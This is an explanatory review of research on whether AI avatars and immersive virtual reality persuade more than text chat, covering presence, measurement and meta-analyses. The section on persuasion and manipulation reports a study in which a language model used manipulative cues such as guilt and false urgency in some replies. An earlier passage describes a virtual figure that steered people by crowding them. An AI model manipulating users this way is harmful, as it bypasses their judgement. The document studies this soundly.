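# Embodied immersion and the persuasive force of AI avatars compared with text chat

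## What are immersion, presence and embodiment?

An AI avatar is a visible, speaking character whose words come from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In July 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, gave paying subscribers 3D animated characters to talk to, and in January 2026 the hardware maker Razer announced a companion that appears as a 5.5-inch hologram on the desk (Hamada and Gu, 2026, *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*). Research on persuasion and on presence bears on whether such a character changes minds more than the same model does in text chat. Presence is roughly the feeling of being in a place, or with someone, that a medium only depicts.

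### One argument in four forms

Suppose an AI argues that a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. The same model, with the same instructions, can make the case in four ways.

| Form | What reaches the user | How the user answers | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | Words on a screen | Typing | |
| Voice | Speech | Speaking | Tone and accent; the speaker sets the pace, and the user cannot reread |
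| Talking face on a laptop | Speech and a moving face | Speaking | Expression, gaze, lip movement, some gesture |
| Figure in a headset | Speech and a life-sized body sitting opposite | Speaking and moving | Shared space, distance, posture; the real room disappears |

An experiment that compares an avatar with text chat skips at least one row of this table. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) acknowledge in *Whale You Go Green?* that their plain avatar differed from their chatbot in having a visible body, a synthetic voice and a spoken exchange, and that their design cannot separate the effects of the three. If an avatar is more persuasive in such an experiment, the voice alone may explain the difference.

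The form can also change what people talk about. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) built the first three forms on one language model and had participants spend about seven minutes with a simulation of themselves thirty years older. Career concerns accounted for 52.6% of the conversation in text, while reflection on life and its meaning accounted for 31.1% in voice and 26.0% with the avatar. Each form had only 23 participants, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The text version also showed a still portrait of the aged participant.

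Hamada and Gu offer a partial remedy, a tool that adds an animated character to a commercial voice AI without changing the voice or the system that generates the replies. Researchers can therefore vary the face while keeping the voice the same, but the argument may still change, because a person who sees a face may speak differently and the AI responds to what it hears. A trial with the tool would measure the total effect of showing a body, including any effect on the conversation. To measure the body's direct effect, a researcher would have to play everyone the same recording, which would no longer be a conversation. Hamada and Gu have described the tool but have not yet tested whether the avatar changes anything.

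Researchers can also study the effect of an avatar's body separately from that of the headset. *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) compared a text assistant with an avatar assistant inside the same virtual-reality headset, so the equipment was equally immersive in both conditions.

### Immersion and presence

Immersion is how fully a display surrounds the user's senses and follows their movements. Oh, Bailenson and Welch (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*, treat it as a technical capacity that researchers can measure without asking users anything, from the field of view, the frame rate, or whether each eye gets its own image. A headset is more immersive than a laptop, whoever is using it. Presence is the user's response, and it comes in several kinds.

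Spatial presence is the feeling of being located in the displayed place. Slater and colleagues (2022), in *A Separate Reality*, explain it by the ordinary rules of perception. When people turn their heads the view changes, and when they bend down they can see under the table. Over a lifetime, people learn to use these regularities to judge where they are, so when a headset reproduces them, the brain's simplest hypothesis is that they are in the place they see. The illusion persists even though users know it is false. It can also persist when they are bored, since a dull virtual room can feel as much like a place as a dull real one. A headset may not be necessary, since Wirth, Hartmann and colleagues (2007), in *A process model of the formation of spatial presence experiences*, designed their theory to cover different media.

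Slater and colleagues distinguish the illusion of being in the virtual place from plausibility, the illusion that the depicted events are happening. Plausibility depends on whether events respond to the user and fit what the user knows. Some participants in a simulated bar fight over soccer objected that soccer fans would never drink in a bar with that décor. But when a whale swam between tall buildings in a fear-of-heights programme, people accepted it without comment. Expectations rise with realism, so a lifelike avatar that behaves oddly may lose more plausibility than a cartoon would.

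Social presence is the feeling of being psychologically connected with another being, and co-presence is the feeling of sharing a place with one. Oh and colleagues use the two terms for the same thing, while Sterna and Zibrek (2021), in *Psychology in Virtual Reality*, found that other researchers treat them as distinct, or as parts of one another. The distinction is still useful because friends who type to each other can feel close without sharing a place, while a silent stranger who stands too near in virtual reality shares the user's space but offers no connection. Slater and colleagues describe an experiment in which a learning program controlled a virtual person like this stranger. The program learned that participants backed away when the figure came close, and it used this to steer them to a target spot.

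The steps in the table do not all raise the same kind of presence. In the studies that Oh and colleagues collected, adding a voice, a video image or an avatar to text usually increased social presence, with a few exceptions. None of the five comparisons between a desktop screen and a headset found a difference in social presence. Those headsets date from 2018 or earlier, and a null result in a small study is weak evidence of no difference. Even so, the pattern suggests that moving from a laptop to a headset adds a shared place more reliably than a sense of connection. If persuasion depends on connection, this last and most expensive step may increase persuasion the least.

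### Whose body?

"Embodiment" has two meanings in this field, one of which concerns the user's virtual body. A headset wearer looks down and sees a life-sized virtual body in place of their own. It moves when they move, and they usually come to feel that it is theirs. According to Slater and colleagues, implicit racial bias showed a sustained fall in several experiments that gave White participants a Black virtual body, although nobody argued for a change in attitude. Bias tended to rise, however, when the scene was unpleasant.

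Embodiment can also refer to the speaker's body. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn use the term "embodied conversational agent" for a system that combines language with a visible figure and cues such as voice, gaze, facial expression and gesture. The comparison of avatars with text chat concerns the agent's body. Findings about the user's own virtual body do not transfer to it, even though both kinds of study may use the same headset and the word "embodiment".

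In older research, a character is an "agent" when a computer program controls it and an "avatar" when a person does, so today's AI avatars would count as agents. The distinction was never sharp, since a person may supply the speech while a program animates the face. Many of the older agents were scripted virtual speakers, which are computer-drawn characters that deliver fixed lines and cannot reply.

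### How researchers measure presence

Researchers mostly measure presence with questionnaires. The Igroup Presence Questionnaire has 14 items on the general sense of being there, spatial presence, involvement and realism. One item, reprinted in *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), is "Somehow I felt that the virtual world surrounded me." For co-presence, *Remote collaboration in virtual reality induces physiological synchrony comparable to face-to-face interaction* used statements such as "I felt like there was someone else in the room with me." According to the review *Social Presence*, the Networked Minds questionnaire measures social presence with 40 items, eight of them on co-presence. The total score alone therefore doesn't show which feeling changed.

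For decades, researchers have disputed how well questionnaires measure presence. The most widely used one, Witmer and Singer's Presence Questionnaire, covers factors that its designers expected to promote presence, but Slater and colleagues point out that it has no question about the sensation of being there. Pilot participants in *What's in a BIP?* (2026) struggled to understand several of the questionnaire's items. Questionnaires can also miss large differences. *Body Ownership Affects the Processing of Sensorimotor Contingencies in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites a study that compared a virtual experience with physical reality and found no significant difference in presence.

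Asking people about presence may even create the feeling. Slater invented a concept, the "colourfulness" of a day, and asked people to rate their previous day on it. Their ratings correlated with their other answers in the way that presence ratings do.

Kukshinov, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread yet Unreliable*, examined 397 presence studies and found that 65% had altered the questionnaire, usually by dropping items. Only 14 of the papers checked that the altered version still worked. They also object to comparing headsets with flat screens on items about feeling surrounded, because those items presuppose a headset. The objection is stronger for text chat. A person reading typed replies can hardly agree that a virtual world surrounded them, so their low score would partly reflect the wording of the item.

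Measures of presence that don't rely on questions also have limitations. Heart rate rises beside a virtual precipice, but a talk about road charges contains no such threat to raise it. The distance people keep from a virtual figure is informative, though Sterna and Zibrek warn that it also varies with gender and the character's expression. Slater's group has had participants upgrade a scene piece by piece until it felt like an earlier reference experience. This method needs no rating scale, but it would take too long for most persuasion experiments.

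Presence scores are most useful for comparing two conditions in one experiment where everyone answers the same questions. They are much weaker evidence that presence causes persuasion, because enjoying the session may lead people to report more of both.

### Persuasion and the size of an effect

Persuasion is a change that a message causes in attitude, intention or behaviour. For example, a message about a road charge might lead a user to favour the charge (attitude), plan to sign a petition for it (intention) or sign the petition (behaviour).

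Persuasion can affect attitudes and actions differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom talked with an AI that argued for a real petition. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with control groups who talked with an AI about something neutral. Across 15 versions of the conversation, the effect on attitudes had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (r = 0.05). With only 15 versions, this estimate is imprecise, and a true correlation of 0.5 would still be compatible with it. The results for particular strategies are stronger evidence. Telling the AI to supply information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising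 signing by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for the best strategy. An avatar may therefore change stated opinions more than text does without producing more action, or the reverse.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into a standardised effect, written d or g: the difference between two groups divided by the spread of scores. Say that users rate their support for the road charge from 0 to 100. The text group averages 55, the avatar group averages 59, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 20 points. Then

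d = (59 − 55) / 20 = 0.2.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means the average avatar user scores higher than about 58% of the text group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The same four-point difference would give a d of 0.4 if opinions were half as spread out, so a larger d does not always mean that people changed their opinions more.

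A simple comparison of two groups needs roughly 400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2). With 23 in each, as in the experiment by Albrecht and colleagues, the effect must exceed d = 0.8 to give the same chance. If a study of that size finds no difference between avatar and text, a small or moderate difference could still exist.

### Persuasion and manipulation

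Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of giving reasons. Suppose the avatar tells the user how traffic changed in cities that introduced a charge, says who would pay most, and answers the user's doubts. The user can check all of this and reject it. Now suppose the avatar looks sad, says that children are ill because of people like the user, and falsely claims that the petition closes in ten minutes. The user may sign in either case, but the second conversation relies on guilt and invented urgency. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation is often covert, so people may not realise how someone is shaping their judgement. Real cases are less clear than these two, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

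The size of a persuasive effect does not show whether manipulation occurred. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in text conversations, in experiments with 10,101 people. On public policy, the model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when its instructions called for such cues, and in 8.8% when they only told it which side to argue. The two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed beliefs or behaviour, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. However, explicit instructions to manipulate did produce more change on one belief measure in finance and on another in health.

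An avatar can also persuade more than text for the innocent reason that people follow its argument better. Some users in *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* felt overwhelmed by the amount of text, and some thought that the avatar's speech and gestures helped them understand. A gain from better understanding comes from the reasons given, unlike a gain that arises because people find it awkward to refuse a sad face. Either is possible under the heuristic–systematic model, a theory that people judge messages by shortcuts, by weighing arguments, or by both at once.

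Deciding between these explanations requires a record of what the speaker did, and for avatars that record has to include what the body did. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight cues, including false promises and pressure to conform, all of which a model can express in words. Their count would be zero for an avatar that made people move across a room only by standing too close to them.

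## Why might the feeling of being there persuade?

A newspaper article could make the same arguments for a road charge as a 360-degree film of a busy junction beside a school. If the film persuades more people, the feeling of standing at the junction may have changed how they judged the arguments, how they felt while hearing them, or what they remembered afterwards. Researchers developed these explanations mainly for films and advertisements, which cannot reply to the viewer. The explanations also concern spatial presence, so they apply mostly to avatars in headsets. A talking face on a laptop may create social presence, but it does not show the user a new place.

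### How spatial presence arises

Wirth and colleagues explain spatial presence in two steps. In the first, the viewer recognises that the medium shows a space and works out what kind of space it is. This takes attention, which a sudden movement or an unfamiliar sight may capture, or the viewer may give out of interest in the subject. The viewer combines cues in the picture and sound with memories of similar places. In the junction film, a bus hides part of a shopfront, so it must be nearer than the shop. An engine grows louder on the left. The viewer has stood at many junctions and so assumes, without turning to check, that there is a pavement behind them. Wirth and colleagues call the resulting mental picture a spatial situation model.

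People can form a detailed mental picture of a place without feeling that they are in it. In the second step they decide, often without noticing, whether they are at the junction or sitting in a laboratory. The junction hypothesis gains support when the view turns as they turn their head, and loses it when a microphone dips into the shot. A rich and consistent mental picture makes this hypothesis stronger from the start, so it takes less evidence to confirm and more to overturn. Spatial presence occurs when the viewer accepts the junction hypothesis. The viewer then usually has in mind what they could do at the junction, such as step back from the kerb, rather than in the laboratory. Wirth and colleagues treat this state as either on or off, although questionnaires score it by degrees.

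Readers of a novel can feel present in its world. Their imagination supplies the sights and sounds, but they need more motivation to keep going than a headset user, who only has to look around. A text chat that describes the junction could therefore create some spatial presence too. More sensory detail does not always increase presence. Wirth and colleagues note that too much complex information can overload people and tire them instead.

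Someone who already cares about traffic policy may pay closer attention and so feel more present at the junction, and may also be readier to support a charge. Duradoni (2026), in *What Makes Us Feel (Tele)Present?*, reviewed research on the psychological factors linked to susceptibility to presence and found that most studies were cross-sectional. They measured everything at one time, so they provide little evidence about what causes what.

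### How a first impression can colour an argument

In the heuristic–systematic model, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken published in 1980, people who use a shortcut (a heuristic), such as "experts are usually right", may still weigh the arguments. The model's bias hypothesis, as explained in *Harnessing 360-Degree Video to Prompt Users to Think Along With Pro-Environmental Campaign* (Shin and Lee, 2024), is that the impression a shortcut creates can shape how people then weigh the arguments. Suppose the narrator of the junction film reports that traffic fell by a fifth when another city introduced a charge. Two viewers may both consider this evidence, but one who already trusts the film may think "so it works", while one who distrusts it may think "they picked the best city".

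The feeling of being there might persuade by making a good impression. Sundar, a communication researcher, proposed that people use shortcuts such as "if something looks real, it must be good", and that the feeling of being there, natural interaction and realism can each trigger them. When Sundar and colleagues tested these three cues on immersive journalism, all of them played some part in how people judged the source and whether they wanted to share the story. However, Zimmermann, Wolf and Kaspar (2025), in *Virtual reality versus classic presentations of mass media campaigns*, describe the pattern as inconsistent. An immersive picture can also make a bad impression, because it may strike people as "all flash and no substance", as Greussing (2019) points out in *Powered by Immersion?*.

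Presence might bias people, make them examine arguments more closely, or add the same appeal to every message, good or bad. An average effect cannot show which of these happened. Suppose presence raises support for the road charge by 4 points on a 100-point scale. Invented figures can show how each of the three could produce that average.

| What presence does | Gain with strong arguments | Gain with weak arguments | Average gain |
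|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same appeal to any message | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Makes people examine arguments more closely | +12 | −4 | +4 |
| Makes people more lenient towards arguments | 0 | +8 | +4 |

Presence would be a fairly safe tool if it made people examine arguments more closely, because speakers with weak arguments would do worse by using it. If it makes people more lenient, it helps those speakers most. An advertiser may care only about presence's average effect on persuasion, but for anyone worried about manipulation, how the effect differs between strong and weak arguments matters more.

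In *Biased by Being There* (2021), the communication researcher Breves tested for this difference by varying both spatial presence and argument quality. According to ASCoR (2021), the University of Amsterdam's communication research school, the aim was to detect the dominant way people process a message when presence is high. Presence made the source seem more credible and people's thoughts about the message more favourable. It increased persuasion when the arguments were weak, which is the lenient pattern.

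Leniency is not the only thing that could produce that result. Strong arguments may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, leaving presence nothing to add. Or the viewers may have been distracted, since a person who is busy looking around has less attention for finding the holes in a weak argument. To learn what people were thinking, researchers ask them to list their thoughts after the message. Shin and Lee followed Breves in turning such a list into a score:

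direction of thoughts = (thoughts that agree − thoughts that disagree) / all relevant thoughts.

A viewer with three thoughts in favour of the charge and one against it scores (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, while a viewer with a single favourable thought scores 1. The score measures the balance of a viewer's thoughts but not their number, which a researcher also needs to tell leniency from distraction. Distracted viewers should have fewer thoughts of every kind, whereas lenient viewers should have about as many as before, with more of them favourable.

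### From presence to persuasion in four steps

*Persuasive communication and spatial presence* (Breves, 2023) analyses 108 empirical articles and sorts them into four strands. Researchers in one strand attribute the persuasive effect of presence to emotion. Others study changes in what people perceive and store in memory, how deeply they process the message, or whether their thoughts about it are favourable or unfavourable. The strands rest on different assumptions, but Breves combined them in a four-step model, which Zimmermann and colleagues summarise. The junction film can illustrate the model.

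1. **Presence creates an illusion of direct experience.** The viewer feels that they are standing at the school gate while lorries go past. The traffic seems like something they have witnessed, where a reader would only have been told about it.
2. **The experience changes how the message comes across.** The viewer may feel alarmed for the children, find the film more believable and take the issue more personally.
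3. **Thoughts lean towards the message.** When the narrator says that a charge would cut traffic by a fifth, the viewer is more likely to think "this crossing would be safer" and less likely to ask where the cars would go instead.
4. **Attitudes and intentions follow the thoughts.** The viewer comes to favour the charge and plans to sign a petition for it.

The viewer's leniency is partly reasonable. Standing at the junction, even virtually, provides some evidence that the traffic is bad, although the film-makers chose the junction and the time of day. It provides no evidence that a charge would reduce the traffic. Viewers are biased when they trust the film's claims about the remedy because it showed the problem convincingly.

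The model also includes inhibitors, which can weaken persuasion or even turn viewers against the message. Zimmermann and colleagues name cybersickness, the nausea some people feel in a headset, and cognitive load, the mental effort the experience takes. A viewer who feels sick at the junction may be less willing to trust the narrator, and one who is struggling to take everything in may miss the argument.

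### Testing the chain

Shin and Lee tested the sequence with 60 people at a university in Western Europe. Participants watched *Coral Compass*, a film about climate change and the damaged reefs of Palau, either in a headset or on a flat screen where they could turn the view with a keyboard and mouse. They rated their sense of presence, the film's credibility and their intentions to act for the environment, and spent three minutes listing their thoughts. Average presence was 3.79 out of 5 in the headset group and 3.03 in the flat-screen group, a d of about 1.1.

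The later links were much weaker. Presence predicted credibility with a coefficient of 0.37, credibility predicted favourable thoughts with 0.36, and favourable thoughts predicted intentions with 0.25. In a straight-line relation, such a coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which one measure rises when the other rises by one. Multiplying the three gives

0.37 × 0.36 × 0.25 ≈ 0.03.

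By this route, a person who felt one standard deviation more presence would have intentions only about 0.03 standard deviations stronger. Moderate effects at each step can combine into a very small overall effect, so a headset that greatly increases presence may still barely change what people plan to do.

The calculation is rough, because Shin and Lee found that the relations were curved. Credibility rose only once presence passed about 2.5 on the five-point scale. This is roughly what we would expect if, as Wirth and colleagues propose, people either feel present or don't, since a viewer who has almost accepted that they are at the reef still feels that they are in the laboratory. Intentions fell as thoughts became more favourable, and recovered only when nearly all of a person's thoughts agreed with the film. Shin and Lee had expected a different curve and counted this prediction as unsupported.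 They suggest that people held back because the film's arguments were rather weak, but this is hard to reconcile with Breves's experiment, in which presence helped only the weak arguments.

With 60 participants, either curve could be due to chance, although Shin and Lee checked that outliers did not produce the credibility threshold. They based their sample size on an earlier experiment that found large effects of immersive video on presence and on commitment to the environment. That made sense for testing whether the headset increases presence, but a study of this size can't reliably show the shape of the three relations that come after that effect.

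A more basic problem is that Shin and Lee's result does not show whether presence affects credibility. They randomly assigned people to a headset or a screen, but they could not assign anyone to find the film credible. Presence may have raised credibility, credibility may have raised presence, or both may have depended on something else, such as interest in reefs.

Skalski, Tamborini and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Humor on Presence and Recall of Persuasive Messages*, argued for the opposite order: credibility should increase presence, because people who trust and like a message let themselves be drawn into it. They showed 58 students a one-minute announcement about campus drinking in the style of a television quiz. In one version the host made sarcastic remarks to contestants who answered wrongly, and in the other the editors cut the remarks. Credibility and presence correlated at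 0.32, close to Shin and Lee's coefficient for the reverse path. A correlation is the same in both directions, so neither study can show that the other has the order wrong. Skalski and colleagues' original model also failed, and they dropped one link after seeing the data.

Some of the persuasion attributed to presence may come from absorption in the story. Zimmermann and colleagues gave 128 people three short Greenpeace documentaries as headset videos, flat videos, audio recordings or printed texts. The headset videos produced the most presence, positive emotion and narrative transportation, which is absorption in a story to the point of losing awareness of one's surroundings. The indirect effects on intentions to donate and to protect the environment occurred through this absorption. Transportation theorists argue that absorbed people lack the ability or motivation to object, so a story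 can reduce resistance even when people don't feel that they are somewhere else.

Zimmermann and colleagues list earlier studies with mixed results on the role of presence. Walewijns and colleagues found that virtual reality affected donation intentions through presence and empathy, while Kristofferson and colleagues found no such role for presence in donations. Shin and Lee cite another experiment in which presence was associated with less engagement with environmental issues. If persuasion comes mostly from absorption in a story, a virtual room may add little to the persuasiveness of an AI avatar that lists reasons for a road charge. The avatar might be more persuasive if it told the story of one family at the junction, but so might a text chat.

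### Distraction, load and novelty

Attention that people use to build a sense of place is not available for the argument. Greussing draws on the limited capacity model, in which taking in, storing and retrieving information all use one pool of mental resources. When a message requires more than the pool contains, people process it incompletely. But an engaging picture could also make people more alert, so that they devote more of the pool to the message. Greussing therefore did not predict which effect would be stronger.

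In the experiment, Greussing had 401 Austrian adults read an online news article about a possible weakening of the Gulf Stream. One group read only the text. For the others, the article included an aerial view of a snowy landscape with an Austrian flag, shown as a still photograph, a 16-second video or a 360-degree photograph they could turn with the mouse. On a nine-question knowledge test, the text group averaged 4.1, the video group 3.3 and the 360-degree group 3.2. The still photograph made no significant difference. The article's credibility did not change across the groups, and readers of the plain text and readers with the 360-degree photograph both rated it 3.8 out of 5.

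The same experiment found no drop in credibility from the 360-degree photograph. Shin and Lee cite it as having found one, and they suggest that dragging a still picture around feels unnatural. Unnatural interaction doesn't explain the loss of learning well, because the video, which participants couldn't turn, reduced learning almost as much as the 360-degree photograph.

Distraction is a better explanation. The snowy landscape contained nothing that readers needed in order to understand the article, so any attention they gave it was taken away from the text. The result therefore implies less about messages whose surroundings are relevant. A 360-degree view of the school junction, for example, would show the traffic the narrator is talking about, and looking at it might support the argument. Greussing's readers also used ordinary screens, and the experiment measured neither presence nor attitudes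 to climate policy.

Headsets can interfere with learning as well. *Virtual reality storytelling as a double-edged sword* (2021) reports that immersive presentation of nonfiction 360-degree video was associated with poorer processing of the information. Documentaries are especially prone to this because the narrator usually makes the argument while the pictures surround the viewer, so looking competes with listening. One of Shin and Lee's participants liked being able to see the ocean from left to right, but added, "My mind didn't stay on the voice because I got distracted." If an avatar explained a road charge aloud, an elaborate virtual city would distract listeners in the same way, and a bare room would distract them less.

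The evidence on memory is less consistent. In the drinking study, Skalski and colleagues asked students which of 15 statements had appeared in the announcement. Those who felt more present were more likely to pick common false beliefs about campus drinking that the announcement had not contained (a correlation of 0.30). They were not significantly worse at recognising what it had contained, but students averaged 88% correct on those items, which left little room for a difference. In contrast, *"Being there" and remembering it* found that among 244 people who had just watched *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, those who felt more present remembered more details of the film but were no better at remembering the order of its scenes. Presence may help people remember what they saw more than what someone told them. But neither study manipulated presence directly, and an attentive viewer might both feel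 more present and remember more.

Novelty could help or hinder persuasion. New and surprising sights attract attention, which should make presence easier at first, but a person who has never worn a headset may attend to the device and forget the message. Shin and Lee therefore measured familiarity with virtual reality. Their participants rated themselves 2.3 out of 5 on average, and the less familiar ones tended to report more presence, but the relation was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Everyone watched the film only once, so the experiment could not show whether any effect would fade with use, which matters more for a companion that someone talks to every day than for an advertisement.

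People who learn less from a message are not always less persuaded by it. Skalski and colleagues, who did not measure attitudes, suggest that people who process a message less carefully may learn fewer of its facts but also think of fewer objections, and that the second effect could outweigh the first. The balance presumably depends on the arguments, because distracted people miss some of the reasons in a strong case and some of the flaws in a weak one. An experiment that gave an AI avatar only strong arguments could therefore find that the headset added nothing, and miss the larger effect it would have with weak arguments.

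## Do immersive messages persuade more than flat ones?

Immersive messages persuade more than flat ones on average, but they increase persuasion much less than they increase the feeling of being there. The evidence comes from experiments that gave some people a message in a headset and others a similar message on a screen, as audio or in print. Researchers have combined these experiments in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to the more precise studies. Most of the messages were films or simulations about subjects such as refugees, racism and the environment. Very few included a character that could respond to the user.

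### From immersion to presence

Cummings and Bailenson (2016), in *How immersive is enough?*, combined 115 effects from 83 studies and found that more immersive equipment has a medium-sized effect on presence. Tracking the user's movements more fully, giving each eye its own image and widening the field of view increased presence significantly more than most other improvements, including better pictures and sound. Showing a more detailed face on a laptop provides none of these three features, all of which a headset has.

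*Present, empathetic, and persuaded* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a later meta-analysis of stories, found a strong effect on presence. Part of the difference may arise because replacing a flat screen with a headset changes several features at once.

In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment with Greenpeace documentaries, average presence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.61 for printed text, 2.72 for video on a television, 3.01 for audio and 3.62 for the headset. The headset scored significantly higher than each of the other formats, and the other three did not differ significantly from one another. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that readers and listeners imagined the scenes for themselves. The difference between headset and television was a d of about 1.2, which is very large by the usual standards.

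### From immersion to persuasion

The effects on persuasion are smaller. Ma and colleagues pooled 25 results and found that immersion had small positive effects on empathy and persuasion, which they defined to include beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They found no significant effect on absorption in the story, but they had only four results on it, so an effect like the one Zimmermann and colleagues observed remains possible.

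Boomgaarden, Nikolaou and Schwabe (2022), in *Changing social attitudes with Virtual Reality*, reviewed 50 findings from 39 studies and concluded that virtual reality changes social attitudes more than less immersive media do. Nikolaou's doctoral thesis, *How good is “VR for Good”?* (2022), which includes the review, reports a pooled estimate of g = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.34), based on only some of these studies, with 24 samples and 1,878 people.

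This estimate is the most relevant to an AI that argues a case. It covers only attitudes, not empathy, intentions or behaviour, and it uses only experiments in which both groups received the same content. It also excludes studies of marketing, so it may not apply to an avatar that sells things.

The same review tested whether embodiment increases the effect and found no evidence that it does (p = 0.80). The test concerned the user's own virtual body, so it does not show whether giving the speaker a body helps.

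The user's viewpoint did seem to matter. In nine samples with 411 people, all wearing headsets, those who saw the virtual world as a member of another social group ended up with more favourable attitudes to that group than those who saw it as a member of their own (g = 0.54). Most of these studies measured implicit attitudes, which researchers infer from how quickly people pair words and pictures. These measures may reveal little about whether someone would accept an argument.

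### What the largest average includes

*Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* (Canet and Marin-Garcia, 2025) combined 85 studies with 11,746 participants. All the studies used headsets to show participants people at risk of exclusion or discrimination, and measured how participants responded to those people. The pooled effect was 0.44 in the 66 studies taken from earlier meta-analyses and 0.36 in the 19 newer ones.

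These averages mix several kinds of experiment, and many of the experiments did not compare a headset with a flatter medium. Forty-one studies compared an immersive message with a less immersive version. Another eight compared it with traditional perspective-taking exercises, such as imagining another person's situation. Another 20 varied a different feature of the immersive experience, such as whether White participants had a White or a Black virtual body. Most of the rest measured the same people before and after a session.

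A before-and-after study of an immersive message measures the combined effect of the message and the headset. Suppose a film about refugees raises sympathy by 8 points on a television and by 10 points in a headset. A study of only the headset version would show a gain of 10 points, although the headset added only 2.

The relevant studies are therefore the 41 that compared levels of immersion. Their average effect was 0.41, close to the overall figure and about twice Nikolaou's estimate. Differences in the outcomes measured may explain some of that gap. Canet and Marin-Garcia included empathy, which had the largest average effect of any outcome (0.48), and a person can feel sorry for a refugee without changing their mind about refugee policy.

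Canet and Marin-Garcia also list the results of six earlier meta-analyses. Four reported an overall effect, ranging from 0.21 (Nikolaou's) to 0.46. All four effects were positive, but they are not independent, because the meta-analyses share studies. The six included 147 journal articles in total, but only 110 after duplicates are removed. Canet and Marin-Garcia took most of their own studies from the same pool.

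Results varied widely across the 41 comparisons of immersion, and about 88% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average of 0.41 is therefore a poor guide to what any one message will do. Some messages backfired. Nikolaou describes a simulation of schizophrenia that, when used on its own, made people want more distance from people with the condition. In a study of bullying, people who watched a flat video were more likely to regard school bullying as a problem than people who used virtual reality.

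The subject of the message may explain some of the variation. Productions about migration, racism and refugees had an average effect of 0.53, compared with 0.09 for those about people whom viewers might blame for their situation, such as drug users and binge drinkers. Canet and Marin-Garcia suggest that immersion works less well when viewers think the person deserves their hardship. If so, immersion may do more to strengthen existing sympathy than to win over unsympathetic viewers.

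However, the second group of studies also tended to give the headset a harder test. Of the nine, two used a phone in a cheap viewer and compared it with 360-degree video that people could rotate on a screen. Two more compared virtual reality with a traditional perspective-taking exercise. The low average may be due as much to these comparisons as to the subjects.

Very little of this evidence concerns meeting a character. Participants in only six of the 85 studies mainly interacted, as themselves, with members of another group, for instance in a video game or on a social virtual-reality platform. The average effect in those six was 0.34, but only one compared a headset with a screen, so the other five cannot show whether meeting the character in a headset made any difference.

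### Headset against screen, headset against text

Experiments that compare a headset with text are the most useful when the alternative to an AI avatar is text chat, but they are also the scarcest. Canet and Marin-Garcia analysed each comparison separately. The confidence intervals below are approximate, calculated from the p-values they report.

| A headset compared with | Number of effects | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
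|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video on a screen | 31 | 0.53 | 0.14 to 0.92 |
| 360-degree video that viewers could turn on a screen | 14 | 0.28 | −0.04 to 0.60 |
| Text | 10 | 0.45 | −0.67 to 1.57 |
| Text, without three outliers | 7 | 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

The headset's advantage was about half as large when people at a screen could also turn the view. Part of that advantage may therefore come from the freedom to look around, which a laptop can also provide. The intervals overlap a great deal, so this is only a possibility. Some studies contributed several effects, which may also make the intervals too narrow.

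The estimate for text depends on a handful of results. In one study, school pupils either read about a bullying incident or witnessed it in virtual reality, and the readers reported far more empathy (g = −3.26). The headset users could not see the victim, who was inside a toilet cubicle, while the readers could imagine the victim's reactions. Removing this result raises the average from 0.45 to 0.85. Also removing two results from another study, which were far above the rest, lowers it to 0.30.

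Dropping results after seeing them is risky, because researchers may be more willing to drop the ones they find implausible. But the remaining seven are fairly consistent, and 0.30 is probably a better guide than 0.45. It suggests that immersive messages have a small to moderate advantage over text, and gives no reason to think that this advantage is larger than the one over flat video. Canet and Marin-Garcia offer the same explanation as Zimmermann and colleagues, that readers use their imagination to supply what the text leaves out.

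Another weakness of comparisons with text is that people can finish an article sooner than a headset film, whereas a film lasts equally long on a screen and in a headset. In one experiment that Nikolaou describes, some participants did not need the seven minutes allowed for reading. A headset group that spends longer with a message may be more persuaded for that reason alone.

The quality of the headset may matter too. The average advantage over a screen was 0.44 for dedicated headsets, but only 0.15, and not statistically significant, when participants used a phone in a cardboard viewer. This difference fits the idea that persuasion depends on immersion. It may also help explain why Ma and colleagues found only small effects, since Canet and Marin-Garcia note that Ma's team counted phone-based viewers as headsets.

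### From intentions to actions

Immersive messages appear to change people's intentions more than their behaviour. Canet and Marin-Garcia found an average effect of 0.47 on intentions, 0.38 on attitudes and 0.14 on behaviour, which was usually a donation. With an effect of 0.14, the average person in the immersive group would rank above about 56% of the comparison group on behaviour.

The gap between these averages is uncertain because the differences between the outcomes were not statistically significant. Only nine studies measured behaviour, and the 21 that measured intentions gave very inconsistent results. The averages also come from largely different studies, so the films in the behaviour studies may simply have been less persuasive.

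Donations vary so much from person to person that a useful increase can produce a small standardised effect. Zimmermann and colleagues asked people how much they would give to environmental protection after seeing a documentary. The averages and standard deviations were both around €50 to €60. An effect of 0.4 would have required about €20 more per person, which is a lot to expect from a three-minute film. A charity might be very pleased with an extra €7 per person, although that would be an effect of only about 0.14.

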